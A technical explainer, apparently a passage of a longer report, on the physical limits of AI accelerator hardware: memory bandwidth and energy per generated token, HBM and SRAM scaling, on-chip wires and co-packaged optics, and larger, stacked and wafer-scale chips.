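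- Nvidia specifies a 100-megawatt data center that does 700 × 10^18 FP8 operations per second. Even if all its power went into arithmetic, each operation would take 0.14 picojoules, and a token's worth would take 0.02 joules.

Memory therefore uses nearly 190 times as much energy as the arithmetic. With Ma and Patterson's lower figure for HBM4, the ratio is still about 85. Neither ratio includes the energy for moving data across the processor, which would add another 4.8 joules at the A100's rate. The arithmetic units also waste some energy because they are built for large tables and fill the missing columns with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 serving small batches can do up to 64 times as many operations as it needs.

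The limit of 274 tokens per second applies when each reading of the weights produces one token. Software can exceed it by guessing several tokens and checking them all in one reading. A "mixture of experts" model also requires less reading, because it uses only some of its weights for each token.

### Serving many users at once

If the chip generates a token for each of many users at once, it can read the weights once and use them for everybody. With 456 users, each byte of weights would support 912 operations, and the arithmetic units would be fully busy. But each user also has a stored context, the numbers that the model keeps for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. The chip has to read all of these numbers at every step and cannot share them between users.

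LLaMA-65B has 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers (*RH+*, 2026). Storing two such sets of numbers per layer, at one byte per number, takes 1.3 megabytes per token. Newer models of this size typically cut that to an eighth, or 0.16 megabytes, by sharing stored numbers among the parts of a layer that use them. A context of 10,000 tokens then takes 1.64 gigabytes. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. That is enough to hold the model's weights and 133 such contexts.

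| Users | Read per step (GB) | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Arithmetic in use | Memory energy per token (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 268 | 268 | 0.2% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 86 | 222 | 2,220 | 1.8% | 0.46 |
| 100 | 234 | 82 | 8,210 | 6.6% | 0.13 |
| 133 | 288 | 67 | 8,870 | 7.1% | 0.12 |

Serving many users cuts the memory energy per token more than thirtyfold, but memory energy is still about six times the arithmetic energy. With more than 43 users, the chip reads more context than weights. Each byte of context supports only 16 operations however many users there are, so adding users can't bring context processing near the corner of the roofline. Even with unlimited memory capacity, total throughput would level off at about 11,700 tokens per second, with less than a tenth of the arithmetic units working on the weights. Including arithmetic on the context would raise that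 share by about a fifth. Contexts of 100,000 tokens would leave room for only 13 users and reduce total throughput to about 880 tokens per second.

Memory capacity can matter more than energy per bit. Karfakis and colleagues modeled a large model served from either HBM or GDDR7, the memory on graphics cards, at the same bandwidth. GDDR7 used 1.4 times as much energy per bit but held three times as much data. When each user needed only 6 to 20 tokens per second, the extra capacity allowed larger batches, and GDDR7 produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule. At higher speeds, batches had to be small, and HBM was 12 to 15 percent more energy-efficient.

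Faster arithmetic is sometimes a better upgrade than more bandwidth. In the same group's model of 144 accelerators running DeepSeek-V3, doubling the arithmetic rate cut the energy per token by 31 percent, while doubling the bandwidth cut it by 26 percent, provided the operator adjusted the batch size each time. Training a model and processing a user's prompt both involve many tokens at once, so arithmetic often limits their speed.

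### Why memory cells are hard to shrink

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. To read it, the chip connects the capacitor to a long wire called a bitline, which it has charged to half the supply voltage V. The charge spreads over both, and the bitline's voltage changes by

(V/2) × C_cell / (C_cell + C_bitline).

With V at 1.1 volts, a cell capacitance of 10 femtofarads and a bitline capacitance of 50 femtofarads, the bitline voltage changes by about 0.09 volts. Halving the cell's capacitance reduces the change to 0.05 volts, which is harder to distinguish from noise. A smaller capacitor also loses its charge sooner, and the chip already has to refresh every cell many times a second. To maintain capacitance as the cell's footprint shrinks, manufacturers make the capacitor taller and narrower, which gets harder with each reduction in size. Ma and Patterson report that DRAM chip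 capacity used to quadruple every 3 to 6 years, but that quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than 10 years.

An SRAM cell normally consists of six transistors that hold each other in one of two states, with no capacitor. Its size has stayed at about 0.021 square micrometers since TSMC's N5 node. The transistors are already about as small as the process allows, and the cell loses its bit if they differ too much from one another. Designers have gained some density by shrinking the circuits around the cells. IT之家 reports that TSMC promises 48 megabits per square millimeter at A14, 1.28 times the density of N2P. That leaves about 0.021 square micrometers per bit for the cell and its supporting circuits together. The cell alone already takes up that much, so it must shrink.

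### HBM4 and its successors

Because the cells improve slowly, manufacturers have increased bandwidth and capacity by stacking more chips and adding more connections. The table, drawn from Ma and Patterson, gives the largest values for each generation.

| Generation | Year | Gigabits/s per pin | Pins | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Chips per stack | Capacity (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 2.4 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
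| HBM3 | 2022 | 6.4 | 1,024 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 9.8 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 8 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

HBM4 has twice as many pins as HBM3E, but each pin runs somewhat slower. Rubin's reduced specification still requires 2.4 terabytes per second from each of its eight stacks, 17 percent more than the HBM4 maximum in the table.

Energy per bit has improved much less. Olgun and colleagues measured the memory of three Nvidia H200 accelerators, which use HBM3E. Each accelerator's memory drew 248 watts, about 35 percent of the accelerator's power budget, while delivering 4.5 terabytes per second. That is 6.9 picojoules per bit. In their model, HBM4 at its full standard speed uses the same energy per bit as HBM3E, or up to 6 percent less at lower voltages. The model extrapolates from currents measured in HBM2 chips, so better circuits could save more energy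 than it predicts. At 6.7 picojoules per bit, though, Rubin's memory would draw about a kilowatt at full bandwidth.

Most of this energy goes into wires inside the stack. *RPU* (2026) cites a lower figure for HBM3E, 3.44 picojoules per bit. In its model, selecting a row of cells and sending the bit to the processor use only about an eighth of that energy. The rest goes into moving the bit along each DRAM chip and through the vertical links between chips. A vertical link has a capacitance of 0.8 picofarads per layer, 800 times that of a one-femtofarad logic gate. Tests on 36 HBM2 chips support this breakdown. Olgun and colleagues raised the power by 29 percent just by choosing data that made one set of internal wires switch as often as possible. Taller stacks add capacity but also increase the average distance a bit travels.

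The price of HBM also rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, according to Ma and Patterson, while standard DRAM got cheaper until prices of all memory surged in 2026. The next version is HBM4E, and Nvidia is also developing a custom variant with its own bottom chip. The variant is expected to have 30 percent higher bandwidth and 15 percent lower power than standard HBM4E (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power*). If the power figure is for a whole stack at full speed, energy per bit would fall by about a third.

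### What the remedies have delivered

Smaller number formats have helped most so far. Storing the example model's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data, which doubles the single-user speed and halves the memory energy. Nvidia's last two generations, Blackwell and Rubin, both do FP4 arithmetic. The switch doesn't keep the arithmetic units any busier, because Rubin's arithmetic rate also doubles from FP8 to FP4. Gholami and colleagues wrote in 2024 that reducing weights to 4 bits was relatively easy, with little loss of accuracy, but going lower was much harder. Even one-bit weights would shrink the data by only another factor of four.

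Caching helps when a chip uses the same data repeatedly. The grid of multipliers in a TPU passes numbers from one unit to the next and, according to Jouppi, uses each fetched number more than 100 times. Karfakis and colleagues found that a model of the A100 that left out its main cache overestimated DRAM traffic by an average of 263 percent. But that cache holds only 40 megabytes, and a chip generating text with a 70-billion-weight model uses every weight once before it reuses any, so the cache can't hold the weights until they are needed again.

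Another approach is to move the computation closer to the data. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing in memory, which puts small processors on the DRAM chip, from processing near memory, which puts them on a separate chip close by. They estimate that processing in memory gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, and processing near memory 2 to 5 times. They still prefer processing near memory for data centers, because processors made in a DRAM process are slow and inefficient, and processing in memory would require programmers to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact.

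Samsung and SK Hynix have built DRAM with processors on the chip, but neither Rubin nor Google's TPUs use it, and much of the recent evidence comes from simulations. This design shortens the distance data travels but doesn't remove the energy needed to read the DRAM cells. In a simulation from *Sangam* (2025), those reads still took most of the energy, while computing and communication together took only about 5 to 20 percent. Stacking DRAM on the processor would also shorten the distance, though *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) estimates a saving of only 13 percent per token for one such design. Some researchers want to compute inside the memory cells, usually with analog signals.

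Designers can also trade capacity for energy. *RPU* proposes a small, 768-megabyte HBM device whose shorter wires would reduce energy use to 1.45 picojoules per bit. It would cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte but provide five times the bandwidth per dollar. Flash memory offers the opposite trade. Ma and Patterson describe a proposed 512-gigabyte stack of flash chips, which would have about ten times the capacity of HBM at similar bandwidth and up to twice the power. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could hold a model's weights but not users' contexts.

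The most radical remedy already on sale is to keep all the weights in SRAM. The startups Cerebras and Groq designed chips around this idea about a decade ago, but language models outgrew the chips' SRAM, and both companies later had to add external DRAM. Nvidia now sells the Groq 3 alongside Rubin. Wccftech lists it with 500 megabytes of SRAM, 150 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1.2 × 10^15 FP8 operations per second. Its roofline corner is at 8 operations per byte, compared with 910 for Rubin, so generating text for a single user could keep a quarter of the arithmetic units busy on whichever chip is working.

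The example model would fill 140 of these chips. Each could read its share of the weights in 3.3 microseconds, so a token would take about half a millisecond to pass through all of them in turn, plus delays in the links between chips. That allows up to 2,100 tokens per second for one user, nearly eight times Rubin's limit. With a different user's token in each chip, the 140 chips could produce up to 300,000 tokens per second in total. They have 41 times as many transistors as one Rubin, not counting Rubin's memory stacks, so this is slightly fewer tokens per transistor than Rubin produces with its memory full. But storing 10,000 tokens of context in SRAM for each of the 140 users would take about 460 more chips.

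## How fast and how cheaply can wires and light carry data?

Making a wire thinner hardly changes the energy needed to move a bit along it. This is because a wire's capacitance per centimeter depends on its proportions, such as the ratio of its width to the distance to its neighbor, rather than its absolute size. *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (Miller, 2016) gives about 1.5 picofarads per centimeter for a coaxial cable 1 centimeter across and about 2 for chip wires spaced 80 nanometers apart. In the industry roadmaps that Ho and colleagues collected, capacitance stayed near 2 picofarads per centimeter from 2007 to 2022, and the latest roadmap forecast no decrease over the following 15 years.

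The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, so a wire from one side to the other is about 2.85 centimeters long and has a capacitance of 5.7 picofarads. Charging the wire to 0.7 volts and discharging it turns CV², or 2.8 picojoules, into heat. Sending random data takes an average of a quarter of that per bit, because the wire changes state for only half of the bits and each change dissipates half of CV². That is 0.7 picojoules per bit, or 11 picojoules for a 16-bit number, close to the 10 that Ho and colleagues estimate.

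### Thinner wires are slower

Halving a wire's width and thickness quadruples its resistance per millimeter and leaves its capacitance per millimeter the same. A signal takes roughly 0.4RC to reach the far end, where R is the wire's total resistance and C is its total capacitance. Both increase with length, so the delay increases with the square of the length. New Electronics' *Imec demonstrates 16nm pitch Ru lines with record-low resistance* (2025) gives a resistance of 656 ohms per micrometer for experimental wires at a 16-nanometer pitch. At that resistance, a signal takes about 5 picoseconds to cross 10 micrometers and about 500 picoseconds to cross 100 micrometers, which is nearly a full clock cycle on an H100.

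Designers therefore use the thinnest wires only for short connections and put thicker ones in the chip's upper layers. They also break long wires into pieces joined by amplifiers called repeaters, so that delay grows in proportion to the wire's length instead of the square of its length. Miller cites an estimate that 50 to 80 percent of a chip's gates are repeaters.

At the H100's clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz, light in a vacuum travels 16 centimeters per cycle. A signal on a wire with repeaters moves at a fifth of that speed or less, so it covers at most 3.3 centimeters per cycle, slightly more than the width of the chip. In glass fiber, light covers about 11 centimeters per cycle and takes about 90 cycles to reach a chip 10 meters away. Better materials could speed up signals on wires, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

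### New metals, air gaps and power from the back

As copper wires get narrower, their resistance rises faster than the loss of cross-section alone would cause. Electrons in copper travel about 40 nanometers between collisions, so in a wire narrower than that they collide mostly with its surfaces and with the boundaries between crystals. The trench that holds the wire also needs a lining to keep copper atoms out of the surrounding insulator, and the lining conducts poorly. If the lining is 2 nanometers thick on each side, copper fills 90 percent of the width of a 40-nanometer trench but only half of an 8-nanometer one.

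Ruthenium has more than four times copper's resistivity in bulk, but narrowing a ruthenium wire raises its resistivity less because electrons in ruthenium travel only about 7 nanometers between collisions. Ruthenium wires also need little or no lining. According to *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026), imec expects ruthenium to start replacing copper in the lowest wiring layer between the A14 and A10 nodes. imec has built two connected layers of ruthenium wires at a 16-nanometer pitch, with a yield above 80 percent. Samsung reduced the resistance of very thin ruthenium wires by 46 percent by aligning their crystals. Copper may still be better in slightly wider wires. Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?* describes imec simulations in which copper wires at a 24-nanometer pitch, joined by vertical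 ruthenium connections, had less resistance than ruthenium alone.

Ruthenium makes thin wires faster but doesn't reduce the energy needed to charge them, because that energy, CV², doesn't depend on resistance. Saving energy at a given voltage and length requires lower capacitance, which manufacturers can get by leaving air gaps between the wires. Air has about a quarter of the permittivity of silicon dioxide, so replacing silicon dioxide with air could cut capacitance at most fourfold, and chipmakers have already achieved part of that reduction with other insulators. Many of these insulators are brittle, and air gaps provide no mechanical support. A slightly misplaced vertical connection can also break into an air gap.

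Backside power delivery addresses a different problem, the power lost in the wiring that supplies a chip's current. A chip that uses 700 watts at 0.7 volts draws 1,000 amperes. At that current, wiring with a resistance of just 50 millionths of an ohm would lose 0.05 volts and turn 50 watts into heat. On most chips, the current passes down through the same layers of wiring that carry signals. Moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer allows it to be thicker and leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Intel already does this in its 18A process, and the change accounts for nearly all of the power saving that TSMC promises for A16. Manufacturers can make this change only once, and it requires them to bond the wafer to a support and thin it from behind.

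### Sending data from chip to chip

A chip has room for a limited number of outside connections, so designers run each one as fast as they can. A serializer merges dozens of internal wires, each carrying about 4 gigabits per second, into one lane at 200 gigabits per second. A deserializer at the other end separates them again (the pair is called a SerDes). The signal uses four voltage levels instead of two, so each symbol represents two bits, and the lane needs to send only 100 billion symbols per second.

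Copper wires lose much of such a signal. High-frequency current flows only near the surface of the metal, within about 0.3 micrometers at 50 gigahertz, which raises the resistance. The insulation also absorbs more energy at higher frequencies. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) puts the loss between a processor and the edge of its circuit board at 22 decibels, so only about 0.6 percent of the power arrives. Over twice the distance, 0.004 percent would arrive. Because high frequencies fade most, symbols also blur into one another.

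According to Miller, the data rate of simple on-off signals cannot exceed about 10^15 to 10^16 bits per second times the wire's cross-section divided by the square of its length. For a 1-meter cable with a cross-section of 1.5 square millimeters, like those in Nvidia's racks, that is 1.5 to 15 gigabits per second. Such cables carry 200 gigabits per second because circuits at both ends correct the distortion, which takes energy. Kohli and Teissier estimate that the whole link uses 5 picojoules per bit over 1 meter. Extending it to 3 meters requires a cable with its own electronics, which use at least another 1.1 picojoules per bit. Links between chips in the same package need much less correction. *Panel-Scale Reconfigurable Photonic Interconnects for Scalable AI Computation* (2025) models a set of them that uses 18.4 watts to carry 13.3 terabits per second, or 1.4 picojoules per bit.

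Faster lanes have provided nearly all the recent growth in bandwidth. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that the links between Nvidia's GPUs became 11 times faster over five generations, while the number of lanes rose only from 32 to 36. Doubling lane speed again will be harder. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) projects that the reach of a passive cable will fall from about 1 meter at today's speed, 224 gigabits per second including overhead, to tens of centimeters at 448. Nvidia's Rubin avoids the problem by sending 224 gigabits per second in both directions at once over the same wires. Another option is to attach cables directly to the chip's package, which avoids the losses in the circuit board.

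### How an optical link works

In an optical link, a laser produces a steady beam and a modulator encodes the data as changes in its brightness. The light travels through a fiber to a detector, which converts it into a current, and an amplifier turns the current into a voltage the chip can use. Fiber loses less than 0.3 decibels, or 7 percent of the light, per kilometer at any data rate, and it can carry several colors at once. Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer*, from October 2026, describes a demonstration with eight colors at up to 32 gigabits per second each. Together, these carry more than a copper lane does, in a fiber with about a hundredth of the cable's cross-section.

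Most optical links in data centers use pluggable modules, which contain the laser, modulator and detector and fit into sockets at the front of a machine. The signal first crosses 15 to 30 centimeters of copper between the chip and the module. A signal-processing chip in the module then cleans it up, using about half of the module's power.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) puts the modulators and detectors millimeters to centimeters from the chip and doesn't need the extra signal processor. Patel and colleagues report that Meta measured 15 watts for an 800-gigabit pluggable module and 5.4 watts for the same bandwidth in a Broadcom co-packaged switch. That is 19 and 7 picojoules per bit, respectively, excluding the SerDes.

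Designers usually put the laser in a separate, replaceable module because lasers fail often and work poorly when hot. The light loses power passing through several connectors, so it must start at about 280 milliwatts. The lasers and their coolers use about 70 percent of the module's power.

Optics can also sit directly under the processor or on the interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring that connects the chips in a package. The table compares the three arrangements. Its bandwidth and failure figures come from Patel and colleagues.

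| | Pluggable module | CPO beside the chip | Optics on the interposer or under the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole link, Kohli and Teissier (pJ/bit) | 13.5 | 8 | under 5 |
| Whole link, Bernadskiy and colleagues (pJ/bit) | 21 | 12 | 4.3 |
| Bandwidth per mm of chip edge (Tbit/s) | 0.4 | 0.4 now, up to 1.8 | about 4 |
| Average time between failures, per 400-gigabit port | 0.5–1 million hours | 2.6 million hours | no field data |

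Meta's figure of 19 picojoules for a pluggable module alone fits Bernadskiy and colleagues' estimate better than Kohli and Teissier's, which allows 10 picojoules for the module. However, Bernadskiy and colleagues work for Lightmatter, which sells the design behind their 4.3-picojoule figure. The figure of under 5 picojoules also comes from a company's own product, a small optical chip from Ayar Labs. The bandwidth of 4 terabits per second per millimeter is a target. Nvidia's interposer prototype is still in research and has no release date.

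### How often optical links fail

The 2.6 million hours comes from Meta's test of 15 Broadcom switches, which ran for about 11 months and accumulated 15 million port-hours. That implies only about six failures, so the true average could plausibly be between 1 and 7 million hours. Even the low end is better than the 550,000 hours Meta reports for pluggable modules across its data centers, but the switches ran in a laboratory, which has less dust and steadier temperatures. At the two reported averages, a network of 10,000 ports would have a failure every 11 days with CPO and every 2.3 days with pluggable modules.

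CPO failures can be worse, though. A technician can replace a failed module in minutes, while a fault in a co-packaged switch that can't be repaired on site may disable 64 ports of 800 gigabits each. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that Meta had passed 50 million device-hours by March and that early results still favored CPO, but that Meta wanted longer tests before settling on a failure rate.

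Larger deployments have begun. Nvidia's co-packaged Ethernet switches entered full production in May 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, reports that the cloud company Lambda is using Nvidia's co-packaged switches to connect more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec. The optics run at a median of 36 degrees Celsius, compared with 51 for pluggable modules, which should help them last longer. Nvidia advertises up to 15 times higher reliability, but Meta's data support a much smaller gain.

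### Why racks still use copper

Inside a rack, copper is still cheaper and more efficient than optical links. A Rubin GPU can send 14.4 terabits per second to its neighbors, which by Kohli and Teissier's figures takes 72 watts over copper, 115 with CPO and 194 with pluggable modules. For a rack of 72 GPUs, copper saves about 3 kilowatts over CPO and about 9 kilowatts over pluggable modules. Copper cables also have no lasers that can fail. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that CPO was not yet reliable enough for the company's main GPUs, according to siliconindia's *Power-saving optical chip tech will need to wait for wider use* (2025). In 2026 he still recommended using copper "as much as we can for as long as we can", quoted in CEOInterviews' *Jensen Huang on technology transition* (2026).

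Copper's drawback is that it reaches only 1 or 2 meters, so all the GPUs that share the fastest links have to fit in one or two racks, which concentrates their heat. Meta expects to need optics for groups of more than 256 accelerators. Huawei already connects 384 with pluggable optical modules and accepts the higher power use. Nvidia plans to connect 1,152 GPUs across eight racks in its Feynman generation, expected in 2028.

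Data already travel between racks by light, and co-packaged optics (CPO) would reduce a cluster's total power by less than the savings in energy per bit. Patel and colleagues estimate that CPO would cut a large cluster's network power by 23 percent. Because the network uses only 9 percent of the cluster's power, the total would fall by 2 percent, or by up to 4 percent if the new switches also allowed a simpler network.

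### Physics, price and manufacturing

Physics sets the capacitance of a wire, the losses in copper at high frequency and the speed of light. Engineers can reduce the effects of the first two by keeping wires short, but no signal can travel faster than light.

An optical signal needs very little energy because it has to charge only the detector and the transistor input connected to it, whereas an electrical signal in a copper link has to charge the wire. Miller calculates that a very small detector, wired directly to a transistor, could produce a 0.8-volt signal from about 0.0002 picojoules of light. Today's co-packaged optics use more than 30,000 times as much. Lasers, drivers, amplifiers and the heaters that keep modulators tuned use the extra energy, and better engineering could reduce much of it. Miller's goal for links of up to 10 meters is a total of about 0.01 picojoules per bit.

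Links can save energy by using many slow lanes instead of a few fast ones, which simplifies the circuits at both ends. Kohli and Teissier estimate that arrays of small lasers at 32 gigabits per second per lane could reduce the energy use of a whole link to 0.75 picojoules per bit. They advocate this type of laser, and they extrapolated from measurements of separate parts. Laboratory optics with 10-gigabit-per-second lanes have used 0.3 picojoules per bit, not counting the rest of the link.

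Yi and Wilkerson (2026) argue in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* that manufacturing is a harder problem than the optics themselves. One of Nvidia's switch packages has 36 optical units. If each attachment succeeds 99 percent of the time, only 70 percent of packages have no faulty unit. Raising that to 95 percent would require each attachment to succeed 99.86 percent of the time. Some modulators also drift out of tune when the temperature changes by a few degrees, and they sit next to chips that produce hundreds of watts of heat.

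Patel and colleagues estimate that the optical units for one Nvidia switch cost about $36,000 to make, half the price of the pluggable modules they replace. But with a 60 percent profit margin, the buyer would pay $80,000 to $90,000, more than for the modules. Buyers can also choose among many suppliers of modules but only a few makers of co-packaged switches.

Some companies are therefore choosing near-packaged optics, which sit close to the chip on a separate base and can be detached for repair. Analysts expect these products to keep selling in volume until the end of the decade (James, 2026, *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges*).

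## Can chips grow larger and taller, and can they be cooled?

Sending a bit to another chip in the same package takes less energy than sending it to another package, so designers want as much silicon as possible in each package. A single chip can hardly get any larger, so designers have to join chips side by side or stack them. Both approaches put more heat into a small space.

### Why one chip can't get much bigger

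A lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time. Its optics keep the image sharp over a field of 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, and an ordinary chip has to fit inside one field. Engineers call this the reticle limit, after another name for the mask. The H100 already fills 95 percent of the field. High-NA machines have half the field, 429 square millimeters, so they would have to stitch two exposures together to print a chip that size.

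Large chips also have low yields. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) puts the defect density of TSMC's 5-nanometer process at about 0.001 per square millimeter, and counts 72 H100-sized chips per wafer. The table uses those figures and the earlier formula, e^(−AD), to compare one H100-sized chip with four chiplets, which are small chips made to be joined in one package. In the last column, each chiplet is 10 percent larger to allow for the circuits that link them. The bottom row assumes that each chiplet has a 99 percent chance of surviving assembly.

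| | One chip, 814 mm² | Four chiplets, 204 mm² each | Four chiplets, 224 mm² each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made per wafer | 72 | 288 | 262 |
| Share with no defect | 44% | 82% | 80% |
| Number with no defect | 32 | 235 | 209 |
| Finished processors | 32 | 56 | 50 |

The whole gain comes from testing the chiplets before joining them. If they were joined untested, all four would work only about 44 percent of the time (0.82⁴), the same as the large chip.

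In practice the gain is smaller, because a large chip can still work with some defects. Nvidia enables only 132 of the H100's 144 cores, so it can sell chips with several faulty cores. According to Cerebras, up to half of such a chip may lie outside the cores. If only defects in that half ruin a chip, a wafer yields about 48 large processors or 56 made from the larger chiplets, an advantage of less than 20 percent. The stronger reason to use chiplets is that a package can exceed the reticle limit. Rubin, for example, joins two chips that are each close to that limit.

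### Larger packages and finer connections

In TSMC's main packaging process for accelerators, called CoWoS, processor chips and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer. The chips usually connect to the interposer through solder bumps roughly 40 micrometers apart, which allows about 600 connections per square millimeter.

Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, without solder. The manufacturer polishes two surfaces extremely flat, leaving the copper pads recessed a few nanometers into the surrounding insulator, and presses them together. The insulators stick, and heating then expands the copper until facing pads join. *Imec demonstrates die-to-wafer hybrid bonding* describes bonding single chips to a wafer with a pitch (the center-to-center distance between connections) of 2 micrometers, or 250,000 connections per square millimeter. Bonding two whole wafers allows a finer pitch because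 the machine aligns all the chips at once. imec (2026) reached 200 nanometers, or about 25 million connections per square millimeter on a square grid, with pads on every chip aligned to within 40 nanometers. *Imec and EVG push hybrid bonding to 200 nanometers* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that imec's pitch was 300 nanometers the year before.

Packages are growing quickly. TSMC took a decade to enlarge its silicon interposers from 1 reticle (about 830 square millimeters) to 3.3. It now makes packages of 5.5 reticles, and TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) gives their yield as 98 to 99 percent. TSMC plans packages of 14 reticles, or 11,600 square millimeters, for 2028, with about 10 large processor chips and 20 HBM stacks. Still larger packages, with up to 24 HBM stacks, should follow in 2029.

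*TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports an expected 48-fold increase in computing power by 2029. Going from 3.3 to 14 reticles accounts for only a factor of about four. The rest would have to come from stacking, newer transistors, higher clock speeds or shorter number formats.

A package with ten processor chips has ten times the transistors of one chip, and at the same clock speed and voltage it uses about ten times the power. Each transistor costs as much as before, plus a share of the package's cost. The only energy savings come from the shorter links between chips, so the arithmetic itself uses as much energy as before.

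### A whole wafer as one chip

Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece. Its WSE-3 is a square of silicon 21.5 centimeters on a side (46,225 square millimeters) and has 4 trillion transistors. The lithography machine still prints it field by field, but wires cross the strips between fields, where a saw would normally cut.

At 0.001 defects per square millimeter, the WSE-3 has about 46 defects, and the chance of having none is e^(−46), or roughly 10^-20. Cerebras therefore makes the cores small, so that a defect disables only 0.05 square millimeters of silicon, compared with about 6 on an H100. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes a core as an arithmetic unit, 48 kilobytes of SRAM and a router linked to four neighbors. Cerebras turns off each faulty core and replaces it with a nearby spare, and extra links carry messages around the gap. The wafer has 970,000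 cores, of which 900,000 are active. It needs far more than 46 spares because a spare has to be close to the fault. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* reports that the first generation set aside only 1 to 1.5 percent of its cores as spares.

The cores have a total of 44 gigabytes of SRAM, with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, about 1,100 times that of Rubin's HBM. Peak arithmetic speed is harder to compare. Cerebras reports 125 × 10^15 FP16 operations per second, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that this "sparse" figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and that the company has published no other figure.

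*WaferLLM* (2025) reports that software its researchers wrote for a Cerebras wafer generated text 38 times as fast as vLLM, a standard program for running language models on GPUs, but only 1.7 times as many tokens per joule. The researchers expect better results as the software and hardware mature. Buyers seem willing to pay for speed. OpenAI has agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, in a deal worth more than $10 billion. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol runs about 14 times faster on the wafers.

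The CS-4, announced in August 2026, puts three wafers in a rack. Cerebras claims more than 4,400 tokens per second for one user of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, according to StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) explains that the silicon is unchanged and that each wafer is twice as fast because it runs at a higher clock speed and uses more power. ServeTheHome estimates the power at 54 kilowatts per wafer, double the earlier figure. Doubling both speed and power leaves operations per joule unchanged. Cerebras also advertises up to ten times the throughput per watt of its previous system. That gain would have to come from the rest of the system, such as faster links between wafers or processing users' prompts on other chips.

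Memory capacity is the main limit. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* notes that each wafer still has 44 gigabytes. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example would need two wafers, which would have space left for 10 users' contexts of 10,000 tokens each. A single Rubin could hold the same model and 133 such contexts. A model with 10 trillion 4-bit weights would fill 114 wafers. A newer manufacturing process would add little capacity, because SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since the 5-nanometer node that the WSE-3 uses. The WSE-3's predecessor already had 40 gigabytes, according to Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*.

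TSMC's SoW-X (System-on-Wafer), due in 2029, avoids this limit by mounting separately tested chips and HBM on a wafer-sized base. It covers 40 reticles, or about 33,000 square millimeters, and SemiWiki reports that it has memory equivalent to 64 HBM stacks. If each stack held 64 gigabytes, like today's largest, the total would be 4 terabytes, 93 times as much as Cerebras's WSE-3 wafer has. But at Rubin's 2.4 terabytes per second per stack, the stacks' total bandwidth would be less than 1 percent of the WSE-3's.

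### Stacking chips, and CMOS 2.0

Chips can also be stacked, which shortens the wires between them further. AMD already sells processors with an extra layer of SRAM that triples the size of their largest cache. TSMC plans to offer A14 logic stacked on A14 logic in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as its N2 version.

imec proposes splitting a processor into many more layers, under the name CMOS 2.0. Brunion, Kunhi Purayil and colleagues (2025), in *CMOS 2.0*, argue that today's chips compromise by using one manufacturing process for everything. Designers size transistors for the few signal paths that limit the clock speed, so most other gates get transistors larger than they need, with extra capacitance that wastes energy. In CMOS 2.0 one layer could hold small, efficient gates and another the strong ones that drive long wires. SRAM cells could have a layer of their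 own, separate from the circuits that control them. This could save energy as well as space, but the proposal gives no measured savings.

*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* lists goals for memory built into the interposer. Density would rise 7.5-fold, from about 40 megabits per square millimeter at N2 to 300 at A2 in 2041. Bandwidth would rise 200-fold, from 0.01 terabytes per second per square millimeter at A14 to 2 at A2. At A2, an H100-sized area would hold 30 gigabytes and deliver about 1,600 terabytes per second, 85 times the bandwidth of Rubin's HBM. The WSE-3 already delivers about 0.45 terabytes per second per square millimeter, almost a quarter of the bandwidth goal. The density goal is harder to reach with SRAM, and the roadmap adds embedded DRAM from A5 onward.

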